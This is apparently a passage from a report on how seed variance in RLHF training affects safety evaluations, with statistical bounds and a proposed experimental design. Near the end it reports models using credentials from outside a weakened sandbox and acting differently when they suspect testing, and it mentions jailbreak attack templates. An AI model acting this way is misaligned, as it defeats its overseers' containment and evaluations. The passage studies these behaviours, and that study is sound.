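No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured safety behaviour across RLHF runs with several seeds of a learned reward model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, do use learned models of human preferences, but their safety test covers one trained policy at a time. They train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model that scores harm. After training a policy, they measure its cost on $m$ held-out prompts and accept it only if an upper confidence bound stays below a set limit. The bound on the average cost is

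$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost, $s$ is its standard deviation across the sampled responses, $\delta$ is the allowed error rate and $t$ is a quantile of Student's distribution. The uncertainty shrinks as $m$ grows, because the test treats both the policy and the cost model as fixed. A cost model trained with another seed could score the same responses differently and lead to a different policy, and neither effect enters $s$.

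Most results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) rely on a single model, partly because retraining takes much more compute than testing. Chang and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours to post-train one model and about 1.9 to sample and judge its responses.

The nested design described earlier, with ten reward models and three policies on each, would fill the gap if every run started from the same supervised checkpoint. Testing all thirty policies on Chang and colleagues' full set of requests, with 20 responses to each, would take only about 56 GPU-hours, based on the GPU time per model they report. The same responses would give separate variance shares for the average refusal rate and for the refusal profile. These shares could differ greatly, because one reward-model seed might make a policy refuse more requests of every kind while another changed which requests it refused.

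## What a safety evaluation of one run can support

Suppose a developer trains one policy with RLHF, tests it on a fixed set of harmful requests and finds that 2% of its replies are unsafe. The developer might conclude that this checkpoint, the set of weights tested, is safe enough to release. Between-run variance does not affect that conclusion as long as the test can detect the behaviour that matters, because users will never use the other policies that the recipe could have produced. The developer might also conclude that the recipe is safe, so a retrained version will be safe too. But the 2% is the result of only one run, and the between-run variance determines how much the next run's result is likely to differ.

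Developers rarely publish the evidence needed to support a claim about a training recipe. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) surveyed the model cards (the documentation that accompanies a model) of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face. Three cards gave results from more than one training run, and none stated how often a run fails. Yet people routinely retrain models. For example, fine-tuning services run the same procedure on each customer's data, and organisations retrain when new data arrive.

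### Estimating a recipe's average

Suppose the developer wants to know the recipe's average unsafe rate and can afford $k$ runs of reinforcement learning. The average over those runs has a variance of

$$\sigma_R^2 + \frac{\sigma_{pol}^2}{k} \;\;\text{(one reward model for all runs)}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_{pol}^2}{k} \;\;\text{(a new reward model for every run)}.$$

Here $\sigma_{pol}^2$ covers everything that differs between policies trained on the same reward model, including the interaction and any evaluation noise. With the components from the invented grid of nine policies, 3.67 and 2, the standard errors in percentage points are:

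| RL runs | One reward model | A new reward model for every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

A developer who reruns only the reinforcement learning is likely to underestimate the error. The results from the five policies trained on one reward model have a variance of 2, so the usual formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{2/5}$, or 0.6 points, which is less than a third of the true standard error. A nominal 95% interval computed this way would contain the recipe's average only about 57% of the time.

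Chang and colleagues give measured figures for a similar choice, with base models in place of reward models. Estimating a data recipe's average refusal rate from a single model gives a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three base models, each post-trained once, reduces this to 1.99. Post-training one base model three times would reduce it only to about 3.0, according to the variance split given earlier. Comparing two data recipes using one model from each put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of six models per recipe.

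A few runs can still show the direction of a large effect. In every setup that Fraser and colleagues repeated with five seeds, ordinary fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful, although the size of the increase varied.

### Failures that occur in only some runs

A training recipe can have a good average score even when some of its runs fail completely. Choi and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, 59 times to detect hallucinated answers, changing only the seed. Most runs reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and hallucinated answers) of about 0.97, but 12 fell below the required 0.70, several of them close to chance. The mean was 0.884, although almost no run scored near that. Across 36 such recipes, 27 had a mean above 0.70, but 15 of those 27 scored below 0.70 in more than one run in ten.

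These recipes use supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, so their failure rates don't apply to RLHF. But two of the four 1B summarisation runs by Huang and colleagues also failed badly, so a developer can't assume that RLHF runs vary smoothly around an average.

For failures like these, the useful quantity is the share of bad runs, $b$, where "bad" means missing a threshold that the developer fixed in advance. If the runs are independent, $k$ runs all pass with probability $(1-b)^k$. The 95% upper bound after $k$ clean runs is the value of $b$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

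$$b_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Independent runs, none bad | Upper bound on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So a single passing run is compatible with a recipe that fails 19 times out of 20. Choi and colleagues recommend 22 or 59 runs, depending on how strict the claim is. Training and testing one of their models, with 14 billion parameters, 59 times took about 2.6 hours. RLHF needs much more compute. 59 runs would take about 5,600 GPU-hours for the 3-billion-parameter search model mentioned earlier, at roughly 95 GPU-hours per run, and about 660,000 GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter programming model.

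The formula fails when the runs share a reward model. Let $b_R$ be the probability that a policy trained on reward model $R$ turns out bad. If all $k$ policies use the same reward model, they all pass with probability

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[(1-b_R)^k\big] \;\ge\; (1-b)^k,$$

so a clean record is weaker evidence than it would be with independent runs. Suppose 10% of runs are bad. Ten runs with ten reward models would then all pass 35% of the time. If a bad reward model always gives a bad policy and a good one never does, ten runs on one reward model would all pass 90% of the time. In that case the ten runs provide no more evidence than one, and the upper bound stays at 95%.

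A developer who doesn't know how much $b_R$ varies can safely count only the reward models as independent samples. Thirty clean policies from ten reward models then support a bound of 26%, whereas thirty clean, fully independent runs would support 9.5%. The same rule applies to anything else the runs share. If the claim is meant to cover new pretraining runs, ten complete RLHF reruns from one pretrained model count as one sample.

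A training procedure applied to new data also counts as a new recipe. One of Choi and colleagues' recipes, based on the small model BERT-base, had no failures in 59 runs on question answering. The same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on a closely related task with dialogue data. A laboratory that collects its own preference pairs therefore can't rely on another laboratory's record of runs without failures, even if it copies every hyperparameter.

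### Picking the best of several seeds

Some developers train several seeds and release the policy with the best result. This may well give users a better model, but the selected score tends to overstate the performance of both that policy and the training recipe.

The lowest of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. In the worked example, policies with their own reward models have a mean unsafe rate of 5.33% and a standard deviation of 2.38 points, so the best of five would score about 2.6% on average. Part of that 2.8-point advantage over the mean is luck in the test. If evaluation noise contributes 1 of the 5.67 units of variance, as it would with about 500 prompts, a second test of the same policy would give about 3.0% on average. A new policy trained with the same recipe would average 5.33%. The winning score therefore understates the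 checkpoint's unsafe rate by about half a point and the recipe's by 2.8 points.

The bias in a selected checkpoint's score can be much larger when the test is small. Verma describes a search agent checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a 500-question test. That checkpoint was selected from a single run, but selecting among seeds has the same effect.

To get an unbiased score for the checkpoint, the developer can choose it with one set of responses and score it with another. Chang and colleagues used the same kind of split to find the requests that most often broke a given model, choosing the requests with half of the model's responses and measuring the success rate on the other half. New prompts are better than new responses to the old prompts, because the chosen checkpoint may happen to do well on the old ones. Neither method gives an unbiased score for the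 recipe. For that, the developer has to report every run, including the discarded ones. Two of the model cards in Choi and colleagues' survey disclosed that the released model was the best of three seeds, but they gave results only for that seed.

### What developers report

Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, mostly concern particular checkpoints. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, Anthropic describes testing several checkpoints from training. Unless otherwise noted, the results come from the final checkpoint. Anthropic bases its judgement of catastrophic risk on the release candidate and on the trend across earlier checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run share its history, so they can't show how much a new run would differ. Anthropic does not mention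 training again with other seeds in its account of the process.

One of Anthropic's rules, described in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, requires it to publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A retrained model with the same capabilities but different refusals would not trigger this rule, although Anthropic also publishes a system card with each major release.

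Sometimes developers and outside testers examine a different version from the one users get. Some of Mythos 5's biology tests used an earlier version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expected the two versions to have broadly similar relevant capabilities but did not compare them directly. The commentator thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation organisation METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. In such cases, even a claim about the released checkpoint depends on how much behaviour changed between versions.

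OpenAI tests its models again after updating them. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* (2026) covers new safety evaluations for a revised GPT-5.6, and its *Deployment safety* page lists documents for the October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. When OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to that model's system card. Testing each release updates the claim about the current checkpoint, but it doesn't estimate how much releases would vary if OpenAI repeated their training.

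Comparing one checkpoint from each model version can show that the checkpoints differ, but not how much of the difference comes from the training recipes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. If the scenarios are independent, evaluation noise in each rate has a standard deviation of at most about 1.2 percentage points, so these checkpoints clearly differ. But with one checkpoint per version, nobody can estimate how much of the drop would reappear if Anthropic trained each version again.

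As Choi and colleagues explain, the US Food and Drug Administration can already authorise a plan for retraining the model in a medical device, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare the accuracy that users can expect, from December 2027 at the earliest. Neither regime explicitly requires an estimate of how often a retrained model would fall short of those criteria or that accuracy.

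### The case for testing only the released model

Users meet only the released checkpoint, which the developer can test as thoroughly as it likes. For behaviour that is common enough to measure and shows up in tests, between-run variance therefore has little practical importance. If every bad checkpoint fails the test, an unreliable recipe wastes compute but does not endanger users. A recipe with a share $b$ of bad runs needs $1/(1-b)$ runs on average to produce one that passes, or 1.25 runs when $b$ is 20%.

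But the released checkpoint will usually be replaced, and what testers learned about it may not apply to the next one. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, reusable wordings that disguise a harmful request. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model but differed in post-training seed, and in 27% of pairs whose base models had different pretraining seeds. A request that succeeded against one model in at least 90% of attempts did so against the other 75.0% of the time when they shared a base model and 60.9% of the time when their pretraining seeds differed. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, a search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. Their figures for shared base models suggest that old attacks are a good starting point after post-training is repeated, but that testers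 still need to search for new ones.

A safety evaluation can miss rare behaviour even if the checkpoint never changes. If none of 3,000 independent test replies is unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate is 0.1%, by the same formula as for runs. A model that answers a million similar requests a day could still give 1,000 unsafe replies. Testing more replies can lower this bound, but the bound may not hold in real use if the model behaves differently in tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic considers their real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result.

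When a test can miss a bad checkpoint, the chance that a passing checkpoint is bad depends on how often the recipe produces bad ones. Suppose a test catches 90% of bad checkpoints and passes every good one. If 20% of the recipe's runs are bad, 2.4% of the checkpoints that pass are bad. If only 1% of the runs are bad, 0.1% of the checkpoints that pass are bad. Two developers with identical test results can therefore have good reason for different levels of confidence in the models they release, because their recipes may fail at different rates.

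### A twenty-run experiment

Whether a developer can check a recipe by rerunning only the reinforcement learning depends on the reward model's share $S_R$. For estimating the recipe's average, $k$ policies on one reward model are worth

$$\frac{1}{S_R + (1-S_R)/k}$$

complete reruns with new reward models, ignoring evaluation noise. Five policies are worth 3.6 complete reruns if the share is 10%, but only 1.4 if it is 65%.

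Even a rough estimate of the share would therefore be useful. The table compares three designs, using the components from the worked example and assuming normally distributed effects. The last column gives the chance that an F test at the 5% level would detect the reward model's effect if its true share were 65%.

| Design | RL runs | 95% interval if the estimate is 65% | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
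| 3 reward models, 3 policies each | 9 | 0–99% | 50% |
| 10 reward models, 2 policies each | 20 | 11–90% | 74% |
| 10 reward models, 3 policies each | 30 | 30–88% | 94% |

The twenty-run design is about the smallest with a good chance of showing whether the reward model matters, and so whether rerunning only the reinforcement learning leaves out an important source of variation. It could not distinguish a reward model that accounts for 40% of the variation between runs from one that accounts for 80%.

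Before training, the experimenter should choose one measure of behaviour, such as the percentage of unsafe replies to a fixed set of requests, and the threshold at which a run counts as bad. The ten reward models start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same preference data, so they differ only in their fine-tuning seed. All twenty policies also start from that checkpoint and use the same algorithm, β and number of steps, but each has a new policy seed. The experimenter tests the final checkpoint of every run and reports all the results.

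Each policy needs several tests with different sampling seeds, so that the experimenter can subtract evaluation noise. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the noise but, as Larsen found, doesn't remove it.

The log should record separate seeds for reward-model training, reinforcement learning and testing. Software defaults make this easy to get wrong. Hu and colleagues document two seeds in verl, one for generating responses and one for serving the reward model, both 42 by default. The second seed controls only how the trained reward model runs, so changing it does not retrain the model. Defaults are also common in published recipes. In a random sample of 198 model cards, Choi and colleagues found 110 that listed a seed, and 92 of those used 42.

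Training one policy on each of the ten reward models before training a second set can save money. The first ten runs are independent reruns of the recipe from the same SFT checkpoint, so they give an estimate of the total variance and, if none is bad, the 26% bound on the share of bad runs. If the ten policies hardly differ on the chosen behaviour, there is little variance to divide between the reward model and other sources, and the second set of ten may not be worth training.

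At about 95 GPU-hours each, the twenty runs would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, plus the GPU time for training and running the reward models. The result would apply only to reward models that share a pretrained base. Including new pretraining runs would take far more compute, since Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for pretraining a single 7-billion-parameter model.

If a developer can't do twenty training runs, one extra run can still show that a difference between two recipes is no larger than the difference between two seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* checked the effect of the seed with only one additional run. Two of the seeds scored 76.2% and 68.7%, and the range across all three was 7.7 points, wider than the 6.3-point effect of the largest change to the data or recipe. The paper recommends running this check before comparing recipes. However, a single extra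 run can't show how much of the variance comes from the reward model and how much from the policy.
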